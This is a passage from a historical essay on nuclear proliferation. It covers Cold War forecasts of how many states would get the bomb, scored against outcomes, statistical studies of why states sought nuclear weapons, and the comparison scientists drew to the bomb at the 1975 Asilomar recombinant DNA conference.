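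Kemp gives strong evidence of what engineers can do, citing an American team of no more than fifteen people that built an efficient cascade in fifteen months around 1960. His argument is weaker on what governments that want bombs do. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used Khan's designs, though on Kemp's view they could have managed without them, so they must have thought that copying would save time or trouble. Libya bought nearly everything and still failed, which Kemp attributes to its inability to run a research programme. Burr notes that experts disagree about whether Khan gave Iran a real head start. If Khan did not, controls on technology can delay only the least competent governments.

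### Whether officials overlooked the risk

Ignorance explains little of this history. Dulles may not have known in 1954 that reactors make bomb material, but the AEC did, and the State Department had published the fact eight years earlier. Canada and the United States both warned India before its test. When Pakistan began to buy centrifuge parts, the Americans and their allies tried to slow it down, but according to the National Security Archive the effort was half-hearted because they put the Cold War first. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a base for aid to the Afghan resistance. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him, but this has not been confirmed.

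In each case officials knew of the risk and accepted it for something they wanted more, such as influence in India or an ally against the Soviet Union. This was easy because the gain was immediate, while a bomb was years away and might never be built. Most recipients never built one. Political scientists have tried to determine statistically whether civil nuclear aid makes a country more likely to seek weapons.

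The consultants were thinking mostly of large power stations, which have so far contributed less to the spread of the bomb than they feared. No country is known to have made its first bomb with plutonium from a commercial power station. India used a research reactor, and Israel used one that France had helped it build at Dimona. Pakistan built an enrichment plant for the purpose. The civil industry gave these countries trained people, published chemistry and an innocent explanation for what they were building.

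## Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb

Forecasters usually began by counting the countries able to build a bomb, as the AEC's staff did with centrifuge plants, because reactors and engineers are easier to count than intentions. In 1957 the State Department asked the CIA to coordinate a study of the "fourth country problem", meaning which states might get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The study became the first in a series of National Intelligence Estimates on the subject, which are joint judgements by the American intelligence agencies. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) describes the estimates from the first ten years.

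In June 1957 the analysts named up to ten countries with the potential to make a few weapons, and thought it nearly certain that an increasing number would have them within a decade. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a review of sixty years of such forecasts, gives their ranking. They put Canada, France and Sweden first because each could build a bomb unaided, and China, Israel and Australia last because they thought each would need major foreign help to make even one weapon in ten years. Three more countries had the bomb by the summer of 1967, France from the top of the list and China and Israel from the bottom. China had received major help from the Soviet Union, and Israel from France.

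### The forecasts and what happened

Forecasters outside the government gave higher numbers. In 1960 three researchers for the National Planning Association, an American policy group, used industrial and technical statistics to identify twelve countries that could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. They listed fourteen more that lacked either the trained people or the money. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all got the bomb later, were not among the twenty-six.

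That October, John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, said in a television debate that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have a "nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. In December the British novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years.

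In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy in a secret memorandum that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, and perhaps many more after that as the cost fell. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Kennedy (1963) gave the most famous forecast on 21 March, in *The President's News Conference*. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He also said a president in the 1970s might face fifteen to twenty-five.

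The table below counts Israel as a nuclear state from 1967, India from its 1974 explosion, and South Africa from about 1979 until it dismantled its weapons.

| Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Jun 1957 | 1967 | Up to 10 countries able; an "increasing number" armed | 3 new: France, China, Israel |
| National Planning Association | 1960 | 1965 | 12 countries able to make a few weapons | 2 of the 12 did: France, China |
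| Senator Kennedy | Oct 1960 | End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 with a "nuclear capacity" | 5 armed |
| C. P. Snow | Dec 1960 | End of 1966 | China and several others | China only |
| McNamara | Feb 1963 | 1973 | At least 8 new | 2 new: China, Israel |
| President Kennedy | Mar 1963 | 1970 | 10 in all | 6 |
| President Kennedy | Mar 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 in all | 7 |
| President Kennedy | Mar 1963 | During the 1970s | 15, 20 or 25 in all | 7 or 8 |
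| US intelligence | Jun 1963 | 1973 | 8 able; China had started, Israel probably would | 2 new: China, Israel |
| US intelligence | Oct 1964 | "Next few years" | India more likely than not to decide on a weapon | Indian test in 1974 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst | 1966 | 1995 | 32 in all | 8 |
| CIA study | Dec 1975 | None given | 10 more with the means and a motive | 2 of the 10: Pakistan, South Africa |

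Most forecasts of the Soviet bomb predicted it too late, whereas every forecast in this section overestimated how many states would have the bomb. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked. Kennedy's figure for 1970 was four too high, and his highest figure for the 1970s was about three times the true number. Beaton's figure for 1995 was four times the true number.

Some of these forecasts are hard to score. "Capacity" in Kennedy's debate remark could mean the ability to build a bomb, and on that reading he may not have been far wrong. His 1963 figures were conditional. A reporter had asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and he was explaining what might happen "unless we are successful". People who quote the figures usually leave out this condition. Burr and Montford (2003) recount that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried for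 years to agree on a complete ban, and on 5 August 1963 they signed a limited one that still allowed underground tests. Kennedy's condition was therefore only partly met, and we don't know what he would have predicted for a partial ban.

### The estimate of June 1963

Three months after Kennedy's news conference, the intelligence agencies gave him a much less alarming forecast. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) estimated that eight countries besides France had the means to build an operational force within ten years. The analysts believed that only China had begun, and that Israel would probably try to make a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. The other six had kept to peaceful work. The analysts therefore expected no widespread proliferation over the decade.

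They also estimated how long each country would need if it decided to go ahead.

| Country | Time to a first test after a decision, as estimated in 1963 | What the country did |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Never sought a bomb of its own |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Had a weapon by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Researched weapons, then stopped |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 years | Exploded a device in 1974 |
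| Italy | 5–6 years | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No bomb |
| China | Possibly early 1964; more likely late 1964 or after | Tested in October 1964 |

Canada could have built a bomb soonest but never tried. The analysts had estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two small weapons a year, would cost only $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and had concluded that political determination would matter more than wealth or technical skill. Their forecast for the ten years to June 1973 was right about all eight countries, though India exploded its device eleven months after the period ended.

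Yusuf is too harsh in writing that American intelligence "completely missed" China's progress. Analysts in 1960 expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, and those of June 1963 favored late 1964. They were right about the date, but for the wrong reason. They had seen a small reactor in photographs and expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have ready before 1966. Yusuf also says that the 1963 estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. Both list eight countries, but the lists differ by two names, and McNamara's countries were ones that might emerge as nuclear powers, while the analysts' were ones that could.

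On 21 October 1964, five days after the Chinese test, US intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that India would decide to build a nuclear weapon within a few years. They also thought Israeli and Swedish programmes more likely than before. Six weeks later the CIA wrongly reported that Israel had probably decided against building nuclear weapons.

President Johnson had meanwhile asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to lead a review. His Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported in January 1965 and gave no number. It warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off similar decisions in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and then in Germany and other European countries. It said that unless the United States acted, more and more countries might start programmes, possibly within months.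 Israel had a weapon about two years later, and India tested one nine years later.

State Department analysts made a more exact forecast that autumn. They judged that Pakistan would probably seek a bomb if India did, and would turn to China for a guarantee, materials or technical help. Pakistan started its programme in the 1970s and did get Chinese help.

### Capability mistaken for intent

Yusuf argues that early forecasters overcounted mainly because they treated technology as the driving force. Denis Healey, a Labour politician who later became Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. This was already false. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), Beaton and his fellow British writer John Maddox dated Canada's ability to build a bomb to 1957, and Canada had not built one.

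Beaton and Maddox listed ten countries, giving the year each could build a bomb and its current mood. They estimated that all ten could build one by 1971, but listed only China and Germany as having a "nuclear" mood, and Germany was looking for an arrangement with its allies. Beaton and Maddox wrongly expected India and Israel to keep abstaining, but their forecast was much more accurate than those that simply counted capable countries. China then tested a bomb, and four years after the book, Beaton published the forecast of thirty-two nuclear states. Few of the countries he added had become more interested in the bomb since the book.

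McNamara's memorandum also contained a better forecast than its headline number. He rated the motivation of France and China as high, of Israel and Egypt as moderate to high, of West Germany as moderate, and of all other countries as low or unclear. Counting only countries rated moderate to high or above, he would have predicted three new nuclear states: China, Israel and Egypt. The first two had the bomb within the decade.

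### Warnings that may have defeated themselves

The alternative explanation is that the forecasters were roughly right about where the world was heading and governments changed course because of them. The Gilpatric committee asked for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, pressure on particular countries to join it, economic penalties prepared for any government that decided to build a bomb, and American assurances for India and Japan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

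The argument holds only if policy stopped countries that would otherwise have built bombs, and if the warnings produced that policy. The evidence that the warnings produced the policy is mixed. According to the National Security Archive, the historian Francis Gavin has emphasized the committee's importance, but George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, does not mention its report in his account of the treaty's origins. Johnson restricted the report to a handful of officials, and the government never formally issued the directive that would have carried it out. François Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, argues that stopping the spread was never an overriding aim of the international community. If so, it is harder to credit the warnings with preventing fifteen or more nuclear states.

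Historians could distinguish between the two explanations by looking at when and why each government stopped. If the warnings worked, the records should show that governments were moving towards a bomb until outsiders intervened, that officials discussed this pressure in internal papers, and that the countries under the least pressure went furthest. If the forecasters misjudged intent, they should show that most capable governments held back before anyone pressed them.

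The June 1963 estimate is useful evidence because it forecast little spread even though neither the test ban nor the treaty existed yet. It based this forecast on what each government wanted. It also assumed that American protection of allies would continue, so it does not show what would have happened without that protection.

### Sweden and West Germany

Sweden is a good test of the forecasts because it was technically advanced, neutral and outside NATO, so the United States had no treaty duty to defend it. Its armed forces wanted nuclear weapons, and its scientists ran a covert research programme in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1958, American analysts thought a Swedish bomb likely if the great powers made no progress on disarmament. At the embassy in Stockholm, the army attaché broadly agreed, but the economic counsellor thought the analysts had exaggerated Sweden's potential, and the ambassador's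 office leaned towards the counsellor's view.

By 1963 the CIA's analysts thought Sweden could have a bomb for its aircraft by about 1968 and missiles to carry one by 1970. They noted that the Social Democratic government had several times said it was about to decide and then put the decision off. They believed the choice would depend largely on how many other countries got the bomb, and that pressure to decide would grow without progress on a test ban or disarmament.

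Sweden's hesitation over the bomb began before Kennedy's warnings, and its causes were mostly domestic. The government had been postponing a decision since the late 1950s, when the issue divided the ruling party and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. By the mid-1960s the armed forces were losing interest too, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and then wound up its weapons research. The treaties probably mattered by giving a reluctant government a respectable reason to give up the bomb for good.

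The United States also sold enriched reactor fuel cheaply to countries that accepted inspections, which made Sweden's plan for reactors burning its own uranium less attractive. Those reactors could have supplied plutonium free of foreign controls.

West Germany faced far more outside constraints. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it had no test site, no significant uranium deposits and no large reactors. In 1963 the analysts thought German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The American embassy in Bonn reached much the same judgement in 1966, seeing almost no chance of a German bomb without a radical change in the postwar order, such as a reversal of American policy in Europe.

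The alliance clearly restrained West Germany. But the United States had brought West Germany into NATO in 1955 to hold off the Soviet Union, eight years before Kennedy spoke of twenty-five nuclear powers, so his warning cannot explain the alliance. Fear of proliferation did influence the narrower question of whether to create a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, which the Americans had proposed partly to satisfy the Germans. Some members of the Gilpatric committee thought something like it might be essential to keep Germany from getting a bomb, and others thought closer consultation would be enough.

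The Soviet Union feared that a joint NATO nuclear fleet would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding on NATO nuclear sharing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a case study in CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The Americans let the joint fleet lapse, and the Soviets accepted that American bombs could stay in West Germany under American control. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969.

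Both cases favour the view that forecasters misjudged intent, though West Germany's intentions depended heavily on an alliance that might have weakened. The better examples of warnings that helped prevent what they predicted come from the 1970s. In December 1975 a CIA analyst named Taiwan and South Korea among ten potential nuclear states and wrote that there was "no hope" of preventing proliferation. Within two years, American pressure had led South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan to stop its reprocessing work. Pressure therefore probably explains why some states are missing from the later lists. It is a much less convincing explanation for Canada, Italy or Belgium, which American officials did not have to force out of a weapons programme.

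### What later reviewers concluded

Yusuf found that independent experts were generally more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, and that both expected the bomb to spread faster than it did. His sources are American documents and English-language writing, so his review cannot show whether Soviet or Chinese analysts made better forecasts. He also says that every country that got the bomb had been on a list of suspects. But the lists were long, which makes this less impressive, and North Korea is on none of those he quotes from 1957 to 1977.

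After 1964, forecasters moved their attention from rich countries to poor ones. They also began to predict chains in which one country's bomb would lead its neighbours to build their own. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains, one of which ran from Japan through the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain. The only clear chain so far went from China to India to Pakistan, and Pakistan's first test came thirty-four years after China's. When Yusuf wrote in 2009, many forecasters expected an Iranian bomb to set off another chain in the Middle East.

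Gavin argued in *Same As It Ever Was* (2010) that commentators who call today's dangers unprecedented forget how frightened their predecessors were. In *Oracles of Proliferation* (2011), Pelopidas argues that American experts share a view of history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that narrows the futures and policies they can imagine. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession*, describes proliferation as slow and "substantially inconsequential", and credits efforts to control it with only "modest success".

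These critics are right about the numbers, but a low count does not show that the fear was unreasonable. Kennedy spoke five months after the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that gave his outcome a one-in-ten chance would have had good reason to work against it. His figures would be a poor central forecast but a sensible worst case, and he did not say which he meant.

In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan gave reasons to doubt that a statistical model could have done better. So few countries have built bombs, and scholars disagree so much about when each programme began, that a model can fit the past well and still predict the next case poorly.

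### Specialists against generalists

The forecasters of the 1960s rarely gave probabilities, so their skill is hard to measure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 on the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

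Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but they had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. The result was better for experts than people had expected from Tetlock's earlier work, which found that specialists were often no better than well-informed outsiders.

The result depends on very few events, because only North Korea, and by some datings Pakistan, joined the nuclear states after 1988. Tetlock and his colleagues tested how much this mattered by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Knowing the subject probably helped the specialists tell the few serious candidates from the many capable countries, which the forecasters of the 1960s had failed to do.

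### The outlook in 2026

Forecasters today start from nine nuclear states and a Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened by the deadlocked review conference of May 2026. Iran was on the CIA's list of potential nuclear states in 1975. It has still not tested a weapon, but it has come much closer to having one, and part of its enriched uranium is now outside inspection. The Israeli and American attacks damaged its plants but also gave its leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb, so a forecast has to consider their motives as well as the state of the plants.

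Expectations of further spread are again high. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, published a survey of strategists. Most respondents expected Iran to have nuclear weapons by 2035, and large minorities expected the same of Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The forecasts are for specific countries and a specific date, so they can be checked.

South Korea has the industry to build a bomb quickly, and about three-quarters of the public supported having one in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul. But its government still relies on American protection, and the country would be very vulnerable to sanctions because it imports its reactor fuel and depends on exports. The debate in Europe is mostly about sharing nuclear protection. In 2025 Friedrich Merz, who became Germany's chancellor that May, called for talks with France and Britain about extending theirs.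 He ruled out a German bomb, which Germany had renounced again in the 1990 treaty on its reunification.

In March 2026, Bloomberg's reporters counted more than twenty countries that might be able to build a bomb. The AEC's count of twenty in 1960 and the National Planning Association's count of twenty-six also measured capability. Of the eight countries that the CIA's analysts thought capable in 1963, only China, Israel and India have nuclear weapons today. But the analysts wrote that the number of nuclear states could rise rapidly if the restraints of the time stopped working. For America's allies, the main restraint was trust in American protection, and South Koreans and Europeans are now debating whether they can still rely on it.

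## Statistical studies of why states sought the bomb or did not

Since the early 2000s, political scientists have used statistical models to study which conditions led governments to seek the bomb and which allowed them to succeed. With half a century of outcomes, they could compare the countries that built bombs with the many that did not. Forecasters in the 1960s had a handful of cases and mostly counted the countries capable of building a bomb.

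### How the studies work

Most of these studies treat each country in each year as one observation, so Sweden in 1958 and Sweden in 1959 count separately. For each observation, the researcher records the country's wealth, industry, enemies and allies, and whether it began a weapons programme or got a bomb. A model then estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the chance of either outcome. Many researchers use a hazard model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the risk in any year for countries that do not yet have the bomb. A hazard ratio of 2 means that countries with a given condition run twice the risk of otherwise similar countries without it.

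In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Singh and Way divided the path to the bomb into three stages. A country explores nuclear weapons when its government seriously considers building them. It pursues them when it takes an important step, such as making a cabinet decision or developing technology that has no other use. It acquires them when it explodes a device or assembles a weapon. Many later researchers used Singh and Way's data.

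The data sets contain many observations but very few events, meaning cases in which a country acquired nuclear weapons. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) used 5,901 observations from 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, and only nine of those countries acquired weapons. More years of data on countries such as Norway or Peru, which built no weapons, add little evidence about why other countries built them. Statisticians often advise having at least ten events per variable in a model like this, but Kroenig's main model has nine events for nine variables. One or two countries can therefore produce an apparent effect, and a real effect can go undetected.

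### Industry, enemies and allies

Singh and Way found that countries were more likely to move towards the bomb if they were economically developed, faced military threats, had no great power to protect them and traded little with the rest of the world. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, distinguished between having a weapons programme and having weapons. They measured technical capacity with a checklist that included uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists, specialists in explosives and electronics, and the ability to make nitric acid, which reprocessing requires. They found that threats and technical capacity helped to explain which countries had a programme, while threats, economic resources and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons.

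Jo and Gartzke also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, though this may be because governments with no interest in the bomb were more willing to sign.

Industry had by far the largest effect in Kroenig's models. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the risk of acquiring a bomb that other countries had. Having a long-standing rival raised the risk and having a nuclear-armed ally lowered it, but each result was statistically significant in only two of the three models that included it. Trade made no clear difference, whereas Singh and Way, from whom Kroenig took most of his variables, thought it mattered. Such disagreements are to be expected with nine acquisitions to analyze.

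More than a thousand of Kroenig's observations were of countries above his industrial threshold, and those countries acquired at most nine arsenals, so a high hazard ratio for industry does not mean that industrial countries usually build bombs. The threshold is much more useful for ruling countries out than for predicting which ones will build bombs.

### Help from another government

Kroenig studied whether countries were more likely to get the bomb if another government helped them. He counted only what he called sensitive assistance, meaning help designing or building a weapon, weapon-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He excluded research reactors, power reactors and training. Three of the twelve recipients he found (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 countries.

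In Kroenig's main model, sensitive assistance multiplied the risk of acquiring a bomb by about eight. Among only the eighteen countries that already had a weapons programme, the figure was about four. The standard error in the main model implies a 95 per cent interval from a little over two to about twenty-eight, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Kroenig reported that the result held when he removed any one of China, Israel or Pakistan, but not when he removed any two.

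Governments choose who gets this kind of help, and a country that wants a bomb is more likely to ask for help. Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry, politics and security, but matching on these factors cannot correct for differences in how much their leaders wanted the bomb. The comparison among countries that already had a programme is therefore better evidence, though it rests on the same three successes.

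The yes-or-no measure also groups very different cases together. Between 1958 and 1965, France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let its scientists watch French tests. Kroenig also counts Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980, yet elsewhere in the article he cites Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers turned it down. He also lists Japan, which never sought a bomb.

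The case histories are stronger evidence than the statistical estimate. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960. In the 1980s, China gave Pakistan weapon-grade uranium and a bomb design. The Franck committee had not considered that governments with the bomb might deliberately help others build one.

### The dispute over civil aid

Far more countries receive ordinary civil aid, so whether it has the same effect matters more for policy. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially when they also faced a security threat. He argued that civil aid makes a bomb cheaper, which can tempt a government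 that feels threatened to build one.

In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they received technical aid from the IAEA on the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel.

Kroenig's article, published in the same year as Fuhrmann's, reported contrary results. He tested whether foreign help with a research or power reactor made a bomb more likely, and the estimated effect was negative in every model and statistically significant in some. He suggested that the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, with countries giving up the bomb in return for civil technology. Suppliers may also have avoided the customers they trusted least, which would produce the same pattern.

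In his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann separated the kinds of agreement and found that those related to nuclear power were still associated with a higher chance of seeking weapons. But a country can sign an agreement without building a power station. Nicholas Miller made this distinction in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, first published in 2017, by counting a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. The table gives his annual rates for 1954 to 2000 and the number of new weapons programmes they imply.

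| Country's position that year | Observations | New weapons programmes | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. When Miller included reactors under construction, countries with an energy programme looked two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme, but that figure depends on four cases. One of them is Iran, which had suspended work on its power reactor at Bushehr when it began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the difference was no longer close to statistical significance.

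Miller then estimated nine models, using three measures of nuclear energy programmes and adding controls for industry, wealth, enemies and politics. In seven of them, states with an energy programme were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the models that controlled for industry and wealth, the estimate least favourable to his argument was that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledged that with so few cases his tests could miss a real effect, so they are good evidence against a very large effect of energy programmes but weak evidence against a modest one.

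Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they classify the same countries differently. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria are among them, and all five are on Miller's list of countries that pursued weapons without an energy programme. These five cases can therefore support both Fuhrmann's finding that civil cooperation raises the risk of proliferation and Miller's finding that power stations do not.

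Each measure has a drawback. Miller argues that testing the effect of nuclear know-how in general comes close to a tautology, because nobody can build a bomb without it. This is a good reason not to read too much into a count of agreements. But he leaves out research reactors, the route India took to its 1974 explosion. His result should reassure a government considering selling a power station under inspection, but it is much weaker evidence about research reactors and training.

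Miller's figures on the fuel trade support his argument that a power programme makes sanctions more damaging. When he wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, while thirty-one had power reactors running, so most of them depended on suppliers who could cut them off. Iraq's history supports his argument about detection. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to enrichment. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could find no Iraqi weapons programme, and that Iraq's chances of a weapons capability by the 1990s depended heavily on buying another reactor. By 1991, Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon. The analysts had assumed, as many people had since 1946, that a country would hide its weapons work behind a power programme.

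### When a programme begins

The disagreement over dates that Montgomery and Sagan criticised affects all these studies, because researchers have to decide what year a government began to seek the bomb, and often whether it did at all. Argentina is the only country that had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars still argue about whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

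The date North Korea acquired the bomb differs by more than a decade depending on whether the standard is having enough plutonium for a weapon or testing one. In the 1980s, American intelligence analysts asked when North Korea would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, they were asserting that it had weapons because it had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two. Its first test came in 2006.

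Miller showed how such choices change the results. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. Two other codings are also defensible. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s, as part of a deal with the United States. If it counts as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with one and 29 per cent without, which would support the traditional fear. If it does not, and the dates come from Bleek's data, the rates are 50 per cent with one and 60 per cent without.

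Kroenig's main result was less fragile in this respect, since it held when he used other dates for when countries acquired the bomb. But his article and Fuhrmann's both depend on deciding what counts as help, which is at least as hard to code as a date.

### Bell's test of the whole literature

By 2016, researchers had reported more than thirty causes of proliferation as statistically significant, far more than so few cases could reliably identify. That year Mark Bell tested thirty-one of them in three ways. He first ran models with many combinations of variables to see whether each estimate kept its direction and significance. He also used cross-validation, fitting models to part of the data and checking their predictions on the rest. Finally, he used random forests, which combine many decision trees built from random parts of the data, to measure how much each variable helped to classify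 cases.

Bell concluded that only a minority of the variables strongly explained which countries had sought or acquired the bomb, and that even fewer improved predictions. He judged the field's findings more tentative than scholars usually thought.

Prediction is a severe test of a proposed cause when the event is this rare. Miller's data contain fifteen new weapons programmes in about 6,200 observations, so a model that always predicted no new programme would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. A tenth of the data, set aside for testing, may contain only one or two new programmes, and a real cause could easily fail to improve predictions of them. Threats and alliances may therefore still matter despite Bell's result, but the result does show that nobody should use these models to predict the next nuclear state, and that a single statistically significant result, including Fuhrmann's or Kroenig's,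 needs support from case histories.

### Capability and choice

The most consistent finding is about capability, which the early forecasters largely got right. They expected that a country with industry, scientists and ore could build a bomb, and Jo and Gartzke's checklist is close to the factors Bethe and Seitz considered in 1946.

The models are much less useful for predicting which of those countries would go ahead. Kroenig found that his variables for threats and politics had weaker effects than those for industry and foreign help, and concluded that scholars should pay less attention to which states want the bomb and more to which can make it. But motives are hard to measure from outside. A variable for whether a country has a long-standing rival treats very different rivalries alike and leaves out what a prime minister thinks of the bomb. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy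 programmes but did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. They include Japan, Finland and both German states, which were all close to a hostile or much stronger neighbour. Their governments' choices explain this restraint better than their access to reactors does.

The physicists and officials of 1945 had even less information. NATO did not exist, so they could not have known which countries would rely on American protection. To predict the Israeli, Indian and Pakistani bombs, they would have had to foresee the states themselves, their wars with their neighbours, and the governments that would help two of them.

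## The atomic precedent in genetic engineering, cryptography and biology

Scientists in other fields began drawing lessons from the atomic bomb long before anyone had statistics on its spread. In the early 1980s the American mathematician Susan Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that physicists had lost their freedom from government control at Los Alamos, and biologists had lost theirs in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to regulate some genetic experiments. Mathematicians, she wrote, were about to lose theirs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The comparison is loose, because the army controlled what physicists could say, while the NIH controlled how biologists did certain experiments and left them free to publish.

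### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and some months later Berg agreed to postpone the experiment. According to an article reposted by the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb.

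By 1974 new methods had made such work much easier. That April Berg met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including James Watson and David Baltimore. In July they published an open letter asking all researchers to stop experiments that joined DNA from animal tumour viruses to other DNA, or that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, until an international conference had assessed the danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. In Time's *Doomsday*, a journalist wrote that scientists had tried nothing like it since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing.

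Both appeals called for restraint, but they had little else in common. Leo Szilard wanted physicists to go on experimenting and hide the results from Germany, whereas the biologists stopped experimenting and publicly explained why. The biologists feared an accident, which would harm the careless laboratory first, so a scientist who ignored their letter had little to gain except a few months' lead. Szilard feared a hostile government, which would have gained a great deal from ignoring his appeal.

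The conference brought about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and a group of reporters to Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. The scientists replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous had to wait. The NIH based its 1976 regulations on these rules.

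Baltimore told the opening session that participants would not discuss using the technique for weapons or for altering human genes. The organisers had only a few days, and they thought safety was a question that scientists could answer. Critics objected that the agenda left out most of what mattered to the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

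Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar looks worse in hindsight. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had signed it, and Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. But the Soviet government was already setting up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to develop more dangerous germs. A debate at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government willing to break a treaty. Still, the biologists who invoked the physicists discussed neither weapons nor rival governments, which were both central to the Franck committee's report.

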